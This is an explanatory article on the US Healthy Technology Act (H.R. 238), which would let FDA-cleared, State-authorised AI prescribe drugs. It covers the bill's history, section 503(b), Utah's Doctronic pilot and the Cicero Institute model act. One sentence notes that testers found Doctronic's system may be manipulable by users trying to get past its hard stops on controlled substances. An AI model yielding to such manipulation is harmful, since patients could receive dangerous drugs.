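# The US bill that would let AI prescribe drugs (Healthy Technology Act, H.R. 238)

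## The bill and its path through Congress

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) is a bill in the US House of Representatives that would let an artificial intelligence (AI) system qualify as a prescriber of drugs under federal law. A state statute would have to allow the system to prescribe the drug in question, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, would have to approve, clear or authorize the system.

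As of December 2026, Congress has not enacted the bill. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced it on 7 January 2025. The House referred it the same day to its Committee on Energy and Commerce, where it remains. Utah began trials of AI prescribing in 2026 and added three pilots in October, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. Those trials rely on waivers of state rules, not on H.R. 238.

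### What the States decide and what the FDA decides

Anyone in the United States can buy some drugs, such as ordinary painkillers, off the shelf. Pharmacies may currently dispense others only on a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law to administer the drug, according to a summary of H.R. 238 by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress, reproduced on the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. The rule is in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main federal statute on medicines, but the States license practitioners. Each State decides through its own statutes and professional boards who may practise medicine, nursing or dentistry, and which of these people may prescribe what.

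States already use this power on AI. In February 2026 an Illinois bill, *AI-Prescribing Medication*, went to a State Senate panel on AI and social media. It would forbid licensed physicians to let AI prescribe medication unless they keep full control of the prescription and full responsibility for it. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, according to the *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), a survey by Manatt Health, the health-policy practice of a US law firm. The State alleges that the company practised medicine without a licence because one of its chatbots posed as a licensed psychiatrist with an invented licence number. No court had ruled on that claim when the survey appeared.

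The FDA reviews products, not the people who prescribe them. A company must show the agency that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and many medical devices, which can include software, also need FDA review. According to Manatt Health, the company UpDoc announced in late June 2026 that the FDA had cleared its AI product, which talks with patients between appointments and adjusts their doses. The clearance did not make the product a prescriber, because a human clinician sets the limits within which it may change a dose.

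Under H.R. 238, an AI system would need both FDA clearance and authorisation by State statute to qualify as a prescriber under federal law. The bill contains no funding, penalties or deadline, as the tracking site LegisLetter notes in *H.R. 238*, and it does not change the licences of human prescribers.

### One text, introduced three times

Schweikert first introduced the proposal on 30 September 2021 as H.R. 5467, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2021* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021), more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That version already contained both conditions and the same list of acceptable FDA pathways. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, and it went to the Subcommittee on Health the next day. Congress Docket's *Healthy Technology Act of 2021* lists no further action.

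The committee that receives a House bill can hold hearings, amend it and vote on whether to send it to the full House. No rule obliges the committee to take up the bill, and most bills go no further than this first referral. If the House passes the bill, the Senate must pass the same text and the President must sign it, unless Congress overrides a veto. All of this must happen within one two-year Congress, because bills do not carry over into the next. Digital Policy Alert's *Algorithm design requirements in Healthy Technology Act* marks the 2021 bill as "rejected" on 3 January 2023, which is misleading because the bill expired without a vote when the 117th Congress ended.

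Six days later, on 9 January 2023, Schweikert reintroduced the proposal as H.R. 206, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2023* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023). Its wording is identical to the 2021 bill's except for the year in the title. This version also went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. It died there without discussion, according to an article in the trade publication Policy & Medicine cited by HealthExec's *Healthcare AI newswatch*.

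Schweikert introduced H.R. 238 on 7 January 2025, four days into the 119th Congress. Its long title in the official record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), matches those of the two earlier bills word for word, and its conditions are also the same. He had now introduced the same text three times over more than three years, while the technology it concerns changed a great deal.

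A few days before introducing the 2025 version, Schweikert introduced a related bill, H.R. 193, which would direct the Secretary of Health and Human Services to issue guidance on how Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays for certain items involving AI. The pairing fits what he had told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW, that his "holy grail" was for newly approved medical technologies to also earn reimbursement. *Congressman Introduces Bill That Would Allow AI To Replace Your Doctor* (2025), an outside article reposted by the Office of Rep. David Schweikert, quotes the interview. Schweikert has also long argued that AI would lower government spending on health care.

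### Reactions in February 2025

The bill drew little notice until 10 February 2025, when ABC News carried a story from the medical news service MedPage Today. MedPage Today's *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) included a statement from Schweikert and opinions from two physicians who work on AI or health systems.

Schweikert argued that medical knowledge is growing too fast for medicine to go on as before. He named drug discovery, diagnosis by physicians, adherence (whether patients take their drugs as directed) and paperwork as areas where technology helps, and concluded that "it is imperative we make this technology legal." The list fits the bill poorly, because software can help discover drugs, support a diagnosis or fill in forms without any change to the law on who may prescribe. Adherence is closest to the bill's subject. Patients may stop taking a drug when their prescription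 runs out, and an AI system that could issue the next one might prevent that, though Schweikert did not make this argument in the statement.

Stephan Fihn, an internist and professor at the University of Washington and an editor at the journal JAMA Network Open, called the proposal premature. He objected that it would cover both very low-risk and very high-risk drugs, and he thought "huge sets of regulations" would have to govern such prescribing. MedPage Today added that the bill did not specify which drugs an AI could prescribe, in what settings, or whether a physician would have to review the prescription.

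The first of these gaps is partly deliberate. Under the bill, the AI needs a State's authorization to prescribe "the drug involved", so a State could allow blood-pressure tablets and refuse opioids. The last gap is harder to justify. Neither condition requires a physician's review, so a State that wanted one would have to write it into its own statute.

Fihn said an AI prescriber "could be a good thing" with proper development, testing and regulation, provided that somebody proved it. He compared AI prescribers to self-driving cars, which he thought people hold to a higher standard than human drivers, and he expected regulators to set a very high bar at first.

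Adam Rodman, a hospital physician who directs AI programmes at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, was more concerned with the state of the technology, which he thought was not nearly good enough for this kind of prescribing. "This isn't sci-fi," he told MedPage Today. "It's just we aren't there yet." He also saw the "huge care gaps" left when people struggle to see a doctor as a reason for the bill, and he expected a serious debate at some point because the field was moving so quickly.

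The American College of Physicians, the professional body of US internists, had likewise said in June 2024 that AI should complement clinicians' decisions, not supplant them. Stewart (2025) reported in *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine*, an article for the medical news site Medscape, that physicians who study AI also wanted more research before any tool wrote prescriptions, if one ever did. Her summary of the bill mistakenly says that the AI must have FDA approval, clearance or authorization "for other purposes", which could lead readers to think that the bill requires a product cleared for some unrelated task. The phrase is a stock formula that ends the long titles of many bills, including this one, and has nothing to do with the FDA.

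These views date from early 2025. Rodman was judging the AI systems available then, so his verdict may not apply to those of late 2026. The debate he expected arrived within a year, when Utah signed its first agreement on AI prescription renewals in January 2026. Fihn's complaint that the bill is too broad still applies because nobody has amended the text.

### Almost two years in committee

H.R. 238 has attracted no visible support in the House. When LegisLetter updated its entry on 21 April 2026, no other member had signed on as a cosponsor, and no member had debated the bill on the floor. Schweikert sits on Ways and Means and the Joint Economic Committee, but not on Energy and Commerce, so he could not promote the bill as a member of that committee. A bill can pass without cosponsors, but sponsors usually rely on them to show a committee chair that a proposal has support. The Give Kids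 a Chance Act, another health bill in the same Congress, had 313 cosponsors.

In the March 2025 trade press article *Legislation would authorize AI to write prescriptions*, McCarty (2025) took the lack of cosponsors as a sign that the bill was not ready. Congress Docket lists only two actions, the introduction and the referral, both on 7 January 2025, with no hearing or committee vote. Unlike the 2021 version, H.R. 238 has not been referred to the health subcommittee. In late August 2026, the advocacy site Modern Action still listed the referral to Energy and Commerce as the latest action.

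In June 2026 Schweikert tried another route by drafting an amendment to the annual defence policy bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026) would have allowed AI prescribing within military health care on similar conditions. It did not reach the floor. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists the amendments that the House took up on the bill, and the only one from Schweikert concerns the use of AI in auditing the Pentagon's accounts. The House adopted it by voice vote as part of a package.

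That amendment appears to be the only other federal proposal on AI prescribing in 2026. Congress's attention to AI in health care that year went mostly to its use in deciding what insurance will cover. Manatt Health's list of congressional activity, which runs into July, includes no prescribing bill, but it does include a dispute over a Medicare trial in six states in which companies use AI to review requests for coverage before treatment. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted, with support from both parties, to bar spending on that trial in the 2027 fiscal year, but neither chamber had passed the spending bill when Manatt compiled its list.

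The Doctors Not AI Act of 2026, H.R. 10210, deals with insurers. As Skeete explains in *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, a licensed health professional would personally have to decide any denial of a claim that depends on medical judgment. The bill would not change the law on prescribing, but its sponsors plainly want a person to make the medical decision, whereas H.R. 238 would allow a machine to make one.

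### What happens in January 2027

H.R. 238 will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and the President signs it in the few weeks that remain. That is very unlikely, since the bill has gone almost two years without a hearing. The two earlier lapses made little difference, because Schweikert reintroduced the same text within a week of the start of each new Congress.

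He will not be in the House to do so this time, because in September 2025 he entered the race for governor of Arizona instead of seeking another term. He told Axios that he had come to think Washington was "unsavable" but still believed Arizona could be saved (*Schweikert jumps into GOP primary for Arizona governor race*, 2025). He lost the Republican primary on 21 July 2026 by a wide margin to another congressman, Andy Biggs (Cooper, Billeaud and Yu, *Andy Biggs wins GOP nomination to challenge Democrat Katie Hobbs*, 2026). The winner of the November election in Arizona's 1st district will take his seat (Michigan Public, *Trump-backed candidates, 2020 election deniers, win Arizona primaries*, 2026).

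Any member of the next House may reintroduce the bill's text under a new number. But Schweikert is the only member who has sponsored or cosponsored H.R. 238, so it has no obvious new sponsor.

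## What it means to count as a "practitioner licensed by law"

H.R. 238 would add one sentence to section 503(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which controls how pharmacies supply prescription-only drugs. The sentence would widen the group of prescribers whose orders a pharmacy may fill. Its practical effect would depend on the rest of the subsection and on several other laws that the bill does not change.

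### How section 503(b) works

Congress introduced the present rule in 1951, and its current text is in the U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*. The rule covers any human drug that is unsafe to use without the supervision of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". A drug may be unsafe in this sense because of its toxicity, the way patients take it, or the extra precautions its use requires. The rule also covers any drug the FDA approved only for use under such a practitioner's supervision.

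A pharmacy may dispense these drugs on a practitioner's written prescription, or on an oral one, typically a phone call, if the pharmacist promptly writes it down and files it. It may also refill a prescription if the prescriber authorized the refill, either in the original prescription or in a later oral order that the pharmacist also writes down and files.

The wording on refills matters because Utah's first AI pilot deals with renewals. If a doctor prescribes a blood-pressure tablet with three refills, the pharmacy can supply it four times without consulting anyone again. After that, someone with the power to prescribe must authorize any further supply. The statute allows "the prescriber" to authorize more refills, which most naturally means the doctor who wrote the original prescription. On that reading, an AI system's renewal would have to count as a new prescription, which must come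 from a practitioner licensed by law.

Under section 503(b), a pharmacy that dispenses a prescription-only drug without a valid prescription is guilty of "misbranding" it, even if the label is accurate. Federal law therefore puts much of the risk on the pharmacy, while State licensing laws deal with people who prescribe without a licence. In practice, H.R. 238 would protect pharmacies that fill prescriptions written by a qualifying AI.

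Section 503(b) also lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services remove a drug from the prescription requirement by regulation when the requirement is not necessary to protect public health. For some low-risk drugs, this could improve access more simply than an AI prescriber would.

### The sentence that H.R. 238 would add

The new sentence in the House bill text begins with "In this subsection", which limits the new definition to section 503(b). H.R. 238 would not change the rules in other parts of section 503. For example, a manufacturer needs a written request with a practitioner's signature and professional designation before it can mail free drug samples, and only a licensed veterinarian can order prescription drugs for animals. An AI system that could prescribe an antibiotic to a person therefore could not order samples of it or prescribe it for an animal.

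The definition would still have some effect outside the subsection, because other provisions refer back to it. For example, dispensing a drug on a prescription that complies with section 503(b) does not count as wholesale distribution, which requires a separate licence. A prescription from a qualifying AI would comply, so the exception would apply without further amendment.

The bill provides that the phrase "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug" includes certain AI and machine learning technology. The word "includes" adds to the existing group, so doctors, dentists and nurse practitioners would keep their current powers, and no patient would have to use an AI.

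The bill's definition avoids the problems of applying the words "licensed" and "administer" in the existing phrase to software. A state would have to authorize the AI by statute before it could qualify, so no medical board would need to license a computer program. Administering a drug ordinarily means giving it to a patient, for example by injection, but the AI would need authority only to prescribe it.

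The phrase also appears in the passages on supervision, so the new definition would apply there too. An AI could legally provide the supervision needed to use a prescription-only drug safely. The bill does not describe what that supervision would involve after the patient has taken the drug home.

An AI would have to meet two conditions to count as a "practitioner licensed by law". It must be "authorized pursuant to a statute of the State involved to prescribe the drug involved", and the FDA must have approved, cleared or authorized it under one of four listed sections, three on medical devices and one on emergencies. The AI would have to keep meeting both conditions, so it would stop qualifying in any State that repealed its statute, and in every State if the FDA withdrew its authorization.

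### Controlled substances and insurance

Opioids and other controlled substances also come under a second federal statute, the Controlled Substances Act, which has its own definition of a practitioner. That definition, reproduced in USLegal's *Practitioner Law and Legal Definition*, covers physicians, dentists, veterinarians, scientific investigators, pharmacies, hospitals and any "other person" whom the federal government or a State permits to handle controlled substances in professional practice or research. H.R. 238 would not amend this definition, and the bill's definition applies only within section 503(b).

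The regulations of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces the Act, leave little room for an AI company to claim that it is an "other person", even though the law often treats companies as persons. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), only an "individual practitioner" may issue a prescription for a controlled substance, and neither software nor the company that owns it is an individual. The practitioner must be authorised to prescribe by the jurisdiction that licensed them, and must be registered with the DEA or exempt from registration. *Title 21 CFR 1306* places hospitals and other bodies that are not individuals in a separate category, the "institutional practitioner".

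The two statutes overlap on emergency prescriptions for Schedule II drugs. These are the most tightly controlled drugs that doctors may ordinarily prescribe, including many opioids, and a pharmacy normally needs a practitioner's written prescription for them. But in an emergency, the U.S. Code's *Prescriptions* permits an oral prescription "in accordance with section 503(b)". If H.R. 238 became law, a company could argue that an oral order from its AI met this requirement. The DEA's rule on individual practitioners would still be an obstacle, but the bill's drafters could have avoided the argument by explicitly excluding controlled substances.

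H.R. 238 would not amend the Social Security Act, which governs Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes). A pharmacy might therefore lawfully dispense a drug prescribed by an AI and still not be paid for it by the patient's insurer. Schweikert has a separate bill on Medicare payment, H.R. 193, so Congress could pass H.R. 238 alone and leave many patients paying for the drugs themselves.

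### What the bill leaves out

The bill leaves the States to decide which drugs an AI may prescribe, in what settings, and whether a physician must review its prescriptions. Unless a State set its own limits, the law would treat an app on a patient's phone the same as a hospital ward, where nurses can see a patient react badly to a drug.

Other omissions in the bill have received less attention. It does not define artificial intelligence or machine learning, so the terms could cover a simple dosing program as well as a chatbot that interviews patients. It requires the product to have FDA authorization, but does not require the FDA to have reviewed it as a prescriber. On a literal reading, a company could rely on a clearance for a narrower medical use, although a well-drafted State statute would prevent this.

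Labelling raises a smaller problem. Section 503(b) exempts pharmacies from many of the Act's other labelling requirements if the label carries certain details, including the prescriber's name. H.R. 238 doesn't specify whether that name should be the product's, the company's or that of a doctor who works for the company. The exemption is also unavailable to a business that dispenses drugs "pursuant to diagnosis by mail". The bill would keep that phrase without specifying whether it covers an online consultation with an AI.

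The bill has no rules on liability and no money for the FDA or the states to do the extra work. Utah's contract with Doctronic, the company whose chatbot renews prescriptions there, suggests how much detail a working scheme needs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to tell patients that they are dealing with AI before it handles a renewal. Every month, the company must report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, and how often reviewing physicians agreed. It must also report any patient harm it learns of. The state can end the trial at any time, for any reason.

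H.R. 238 contains nothing like this. One reasonable defence of its brevity is that section 503(b) also has no rules on how a human doctor should examine a patient or keep records, because Congress leaves those matters to the States. But States have a century of medical licensing law to apply to doctors and would have to start almost from scratch for AI. The bill would let a State authorize an AI prescriber with a one-line provision.

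### Some hard cases

When software drafts a prescription and a doctor checks and signs it, the doctor is the practitioner. Section 503(b) already allows a pharmacy to fill that prescription, and H.R. 238 would not change this. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* sets up a similar arrangement for the first phase of Doctronic's pilot, in which a licensed practitioner has to authorize every request. This kind of arrangement becomes doubtful only if the doctor stops reading the drafts. Section 503(b) has no test for how careful a review must be, so a dispute about a doctor who signed hundreds of drafts unread would probably go to a State medical board first.

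An AI that renews drugs under a doctor's name without the doctor seeing the case is harder to classify. According to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, clinicians in Utah's plan review the first 250 renewals in a class of drugs, after which the AI may approve others in that class on its own. A company running such an AI might then argue that a doctor is still the prescriber because the doctor approved the AI's rules in advance. Doctors do something similar when they authorize refills.

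I think this argument is weak.

A refill is a doctor's decision about one patient's prescription, whereas a general instruction to software covers patients the doctor may never have met. Doctronic's marketing also weakens the case for treating the doctor as the prescriber. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) quotes the company's promise of a "comprehensive medical assessment" that mirrors a physician's decision-making. If the software makes both the assessment and the decision, it is hard to see the doctor as the prescriber. H.R. 238 would let a qualifying AI prescribe in its own right, but putting a doctor's name on the prescription would not qualify an AI that failed either of the bill's conditions.

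If a patient asked an AI for an opioid, the DEA's rules would still require an individual practitioner, even if a State statute listed the drug and the FDA had cleared the software. The AI would have to refuse or pass the request to a clinician with a DEA registration. Utah's AI office reports that Doctronic's system has hard stops against unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances. These stops need to be robust, because outside testers found that the system may be vulnerable to users who deliberately try to manipulate it.

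Finally, H.R. 238 would not force a pharmacist to fill an AI's prescription they doubted, because section 503(b) limits when a pharmacy may dispense a drug but never requires it to. Under state law, pharmacists are also expected to use their judgement. In Utah Code's *Pharmacy Practice Act*, dispensing includes the "interpretation, evaluation, and implementation" of a practitioner's order. For controlled substances, the Code of Federal Regulations gives the pharmacist a "corresponding responsibility" for proper prescribing, with penalties for knowingly filling an invalid prescription.

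Pharmacists would have difficulty checking whether an AI's prescription was valid. They can check a doctor's by looking up the doctor's licence and telephoning the surgery. For an AI's prescription, they would need to know whether the State had authorized that system for that drug and whether its FDA authorization was still in force, but the bill would create no register of qualifying systems. Nor does it explain which State is "the State involved" when the patient lives in one and the pharmacy is in another. The law firm Quarles raises the same problem about Utah's existing pilot in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, asking how a pharmacy in another State should treat a renewal that an AI issued under Utah's policy.

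### Whether federal law needs to change

The bill's long title in the official U.S. House of Representatives record gives its purpose as "to clarify" that AI can qualify as a prescriber, which implies that AI might qualify already. Utah and Doctronic take a similar view. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) reports their argument that the power to prescribe falls under medical practice law, which is a matter for the states.

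There is a good argument for that position. Section 503(b) refers to practitioners "licensed by law" and leaves the licensing to the States. States have given prescribing powers to nurse practitioners and other professionals without Congress changing the phrase. The FDA's rules on drug samples in the Code of Federal Regulations likewise define a licensed practitioner as "any person licensed or authorized by State law to prescribe drugs". Defenders of the position can argue that if State authorization is enough for a nurse, it should also be enough for software.

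The word "person" makes it difficult to count software as a practitioner. A nurse practitioner is a person with a licence, but software is not a person and, in Utah, does not hold a licence. The State's contract with Doctronic waives named rules but expressly leaves the company subject to all other federal and State law and responsible for obtaining any further permits. A State's promise not to enforce its own rules against an AI does not obviously make the AI a practitioner "licensed by law" for federal purposes.

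University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal* describes an article in which scholars question whether AI prescribing amounts to misbranding, which can carry civil or criminal penalties. Bressman takes the bill in Congress as a sign that the law is "at minimum, unsettled". The bill is weak evidence for this, because one member's unenacted proposal does not show what the present statute means, and this one is presented as a clarification. The wording of section 503(b) is a better reason to think the law is unsettled.

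H.R. 238 would count an AI as a "practitioner licensed by law" if it had both State and FDA authorization. The bill could weaken the case for other AI systems. At present, a company can argue that a State's permission is enough. If Congress listed conditions for an AI prescriber, a court would probably conclude that an AI without FDA authorization did not qualify, although the bill's use of the word "includes" leaves some room for argument. The bill might therefore restrict State experiments that are already under way.

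### The June 2026 amendment for military health care

Schweikert's June 2026 amendment sought a similar result by different legal means. It would have applied to military hospitals and clinics and to TRICARE, the health insurance programme for service members, military retirees and their families. The table compares its text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, with H.R. 238.

| | H.R. 238 | June 2026 amendment |
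|---|---|---|
| Law it would change | Section 503(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Section 1094 of title 10 of the US Code, on licences for military health professionals |
| Status of the AI | Counts as a practitioner | Its prescription has the same effect as a licensed provider's |
| State condition | A State statute covering the drug | The same, or a Defense Department process for patients abroad |
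| FDA condition | Approval, clearance or authorization under four listed sections | The same |
| Laws on licensing prescribers | Leaves them alone | Overrides them within the military pharmacy programme |

Inside the United States, the override would have had a narrow effect, because the AI would still have needed a State statute for each drug. The override would mainly have helped where a State's new AI statute conflicted with older licensing laws that reserve prescribing to people. It would have mattered more abroad, where no State statute would have been necessary and the Secretary of Defense could have chosen whatever process he considered appropriate. The text set no standard for that process, so an AI might have been able to prescribe at a base in Germany before any State had authorized it, though it would still have needed the FDA's authorization.

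The amendment came closer to dealing with payment than H.R. 238 does, because it named the military's pharmacy benefits programme. But it would not have changed section 503(b), so an ordinary pharmacy filling an AI's prescription for a TRICARE patient would still have had to consider whether the AI was a practitioner licensed by law. The amendment treated the prescription as if a licensed provider had written it, but only for the military programme, and a court might not have extended that treatment to the rule on misbranding.

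Schweikert offered the amendment to H.R. 8800, the defence authorization bill for the 2027 fiscal year. It was number 1219 of more than 1,250 amendments on the House Rules Committee's list, where it is marked as late. The deadline was 18 June, and the printed text is dated 20 June. The committee's summary wrongly calls the amendment identical to H.R. 238 and wrongly describes H.R. 238 as "reported", meaning that a committee had sent it to the full House.

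The Rules Committee decides which amendments the House may debate on a bill like this one. It never selected Schweikert's, whose status remained "Submitted". The House rejected the committee's first set of debate terms by 198 votes to 224 on 30 June, then accepted a second set by 214 to 211 on 21 July. Both sets allowed only amendments the committee had chosen. The House then passed the defence bill largely along party lines, but the bill remained stalled in the Senate, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

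## The first condition: authorization by a State

To meet the first condition in H.R. 238, an AI system must be "authorized pursuant to a statute of the State involved to prescribe the drug involved". No State appears to have enacted a statute that clearly gives such authorization. Utah lets a company use AI to renew prescriptions, but under a temporary waiver, which may not satisfy the bill.

### What would count as authorization

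A statute that names drugs is the simplest case. If a legislature allowed AI systems to prescribe three common blood-pressure tablets, an AI in that State would meet the condition only for those three drugs. A statute could also cover a whole class, such as every prescription drug that is not a controlled substance, and an AI would then meet the condition for each drug in the class.

"Pursuant to" ordinarily means "under the authority of", so a statute could let a health department or licensing board draw up the formulary, the list of drugs that the AI may prescribe. States license doctors in much the same way, with a statute setting the terms and a board issuing each licence. But a board or governor that allowed AI prescribing without a statute would not meet the condition.

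The bill's operative text requires a statute, while its long title in the official U.S. House of Representatives record refers only to technologies "authorized by the State involved". Courts sometimes use a title to interpret unclear wording, but a title cannot override the operative text.

A general licence for companies that provide AI care may not meet this condition. H.R. 238 requires the technology to be authorized to prescribe, so a company's licence would count only if it also covered what the software does. A statute that let doctors delegate prescribing to an AI might also fall short, because the doctor might still legally be the prescriber.

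No AI could meet the condition in a State that has no statute on AI prescribing. A legislature that opposed AI prescribers could therefore keep them from qualifying under H.R. 238 without passing a law.

### How Utah's waivers work

Utah's legislature created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 through SB 149. The office can temporarily waive specific rules so that the State can test AI in any industry, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) calls the programme a "learning laboratory". One of its purposes is to recommend new laws, and the office must report to a legislative committee before 30 November each year.

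A company that wants a waiver applies for a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that suspends named rules for a limited trial. It must show that it has the expertise and money to run the trial and a plan to monitor the risks. It must also show that the possible benefits to consumers are substantial and that the trial is suitably small. The agreement sets the limits on use, the safeguards and the reports the company must make. The office must audit the trial regularly.

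Doctronic's agreement, published by the Utah Department of Commerce, allows the company to use its AI to "authorize the renewal" of a Utah resident's prescription. The State's Division of Professional Licensing also promises to "forgo any enforcement action" for unlawful conduct, including practising without a licence, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. The division makes a similar promise to Doctronic's clinicians if they serve only as a renewal's named prescriber and do not deal directly with the patient.

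The promise binds only the licensing division. Harmed patients can still sue, and other State bodies can seek any legal remedy.

The agreement lasts 12 months. The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, although the State's medical board dates it to 6 January 2026. If the first term began at signing, it ended in October 2026. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that the pilot was still in its initial phase in early November, so Utah has presumably extended the agreement.

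The contract allows one extension of up to 12 months. Since 6 May 2026, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) has allowed the office to grant two extensions, so a trial can now run for three years. Doctronic would need to have its contract changed to use the third year.

The State's doctors had little say in the decision. In a letter of 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the board had learned of the agreement late and recommended suspending the programme immediately pending further discussion. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, replying that the board's role was advisory and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It also objected that the members had acted outside a public meeting. The law firm Hooper Lundy thinks similar disputes may arise in Arizona,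 Delaware and Texas, which also have "sandboxes", programmes for testing products under relaxed rules.

### Whether a waiver is authorization "pursuant to a statute"

A company in Doctronic's position could argue that its permission comes from a statute, because the legislature gave the office the power to make these agreements. The 2026 amendments strengthen that argument. The old law defined regulatory mitigation mainly as gentler treatment for violations, such as reduced fines or time to correct a problem. Under the new definition, an agreement "permits a participant to use or deploy" AI despite a law that might otherwise impede it, and permission is close to authorization in ordinary English. The company could add that its formulary identifies each drug involved.

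Opponents could answer that Utah's legislature has allowed an office to run experiments with AI but has never decided that an AI may prescribe anything. The act that created the office does not mention drugs. Under the act, an agreement is not an "endorsement or approval from the state" and gives the company no right or licence to stay in the programme.

Much of the agreement is also a promise not to punish, which does not change the underlying law. The permission in Doctronic's contract belongs to the company, covers only prescription renewals, and allows for a clinician to be the named prescriber. A court could easily conclude that the AI itself has no authority to prescribe.

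The opponents have the better argument, though it is weaker than it was before May 2026. The clause about endorsement may mean only that Utah does not vouch for the product. But it is harder to explain why Congress would have required a "statute" if an agency's temporary contract were enough. A pharmacy that relied on a waiver would risk a misbranding charge if a court disagreed, so a cautious pharmacy would probably wait for clearer law.

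The 2026 amendments also created a second kind of contract, the "joint interpretation agreement", which clarifies how an existing State law applies to an AI. Utah might be able to use one to classify an AI as a prescriber. That would answer the objection about unpunished violations, since the State would be treating the conduct as lawful. But an agency cannot interpret a statute to include a prescriber that its wording excludes, and these agreements expire on the same timetable, so a short statute listing the drugs would be much safer.

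### The Cicero Institute's model act

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a much more detailed law for States to adopt, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). It published version 2.0 on 17 August 2026 and version 2.1 on 25 September. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay in a publication on medicine and AI, includes the main terms of the August text in its account of version 2.1.

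The act would create a new type of healthcare provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". Each provider would be a company whose licence states how independently its AI may work. A licensed human can intervene at the supervised level, while at the fully autonomous level the AI may diagnose, treat or prescribe without human supervision of each case. Companies at both levels could issue orders for prescription drugs within their approved scope, except controlled substances.

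A State that enacted this act would probably meet the first condition of H.R. 238. Although the licence belongs to a company, the act defines fully autonomous AI as AI "authorized to independently diagnose, treat, triage, or prescribe", which is close to the bill's wording. It is less certain that AI at the supervised level would meet the condition, because the definition of that level does not mention prescribing.

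The act is a poor fit for the bill's second condition. Its Class B licence is for products with FDA authorization, but its Class A licence is for services that do not rely on the FDA, so an AI with only a Class A licence would fail H.R. 238's test. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act memo* (2026) promoted the scheme in January as a way to deploy AI "without waiting for multi-year federal device clearances". The act does not authorize anything that federal law expressly prohibits, so it would remain unclear whether pharmacies may lawfully fill prescriptions from a holder of only a Class A licence.

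#### Getting a licence

A company would apply to the director of the State's licensing division, who would have 30 days to decide whether the application was complete and another 90 days to grant or refuse a licence. The second period could be extended to 120 days if the company's plans for collecting data needed a full ethics review. If the director missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence once it swore, under penalty of perjury, that it met the minimum requirements on insurance, safety and reporting. This licence would last for 90 days or until the director decided, whichever came first.

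The deadline is meant to stop officials from blocking an application by ignoring it. But it would put patients at risk if the agency were short of staff, because a company could begin treating people based only on its own statement. The clause does not limit automatic licences to supervised AI.

An ordinary provisional licence would last at least two years, unless the company supplied the required evidence sooner. During that time the director could choose to cap the number of patients, limit the conditions the AI treats, or require physicians to check a set number of cases first. Patients could use the service despite caps on numbers or location if a physician confirmed that they met one of six criteria, such as living in an area short of health professionals.

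To obtain a full licence, the company would have to show that its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. The act would leave each State's director to set the benchmarks. At a conference that Tanner covered, Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, asked whether 95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and said that nobody knew.

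#### Who could restrict the AI

The act would make it easier to license an AI provider than to restrict one. A nine-member board would advise the director. It would have four licensed healthcare professionals, four experts in fields such as technology or patient safety, and one member of the public. The governor would appoint the members and could remove them at any time. Any rule that materially narrowed what AI providers may do would need a two-thirds vote, so any four members could block it. The director would also have to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy.

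Under the model act, no other licensing board could discipline or supervise an AI provider, or restrict doctors' lawful use of its services. The Cicero Institute's web summary says the provisional period lets "the Medical Board" verify safety data, but the August text gives that job to the director. The medical board would have no formal role, whereas in Utah it could at least ask for a suspension and expect a reply.

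Cicero defends these limits by arguing that existing professions may use safety rules to keep out competitors. That can happen, and Utah's officials also rejected the doctors' advice. But companies have financial interests too, and the two-thirds rule guards only against the professions' interests. Nonalgorithmic makes the same criticism of the act's damages cap and insurance provisions.

#### Liability

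A patient who relied on a licensed AI service would have a legal relationship with the company that runs it, and the company would owe the patient the same duties of care and confidentiality as a doctor. The company would need malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's (the act's example is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total) and a bond of at least $50,000 for claims the insurance did not cover.

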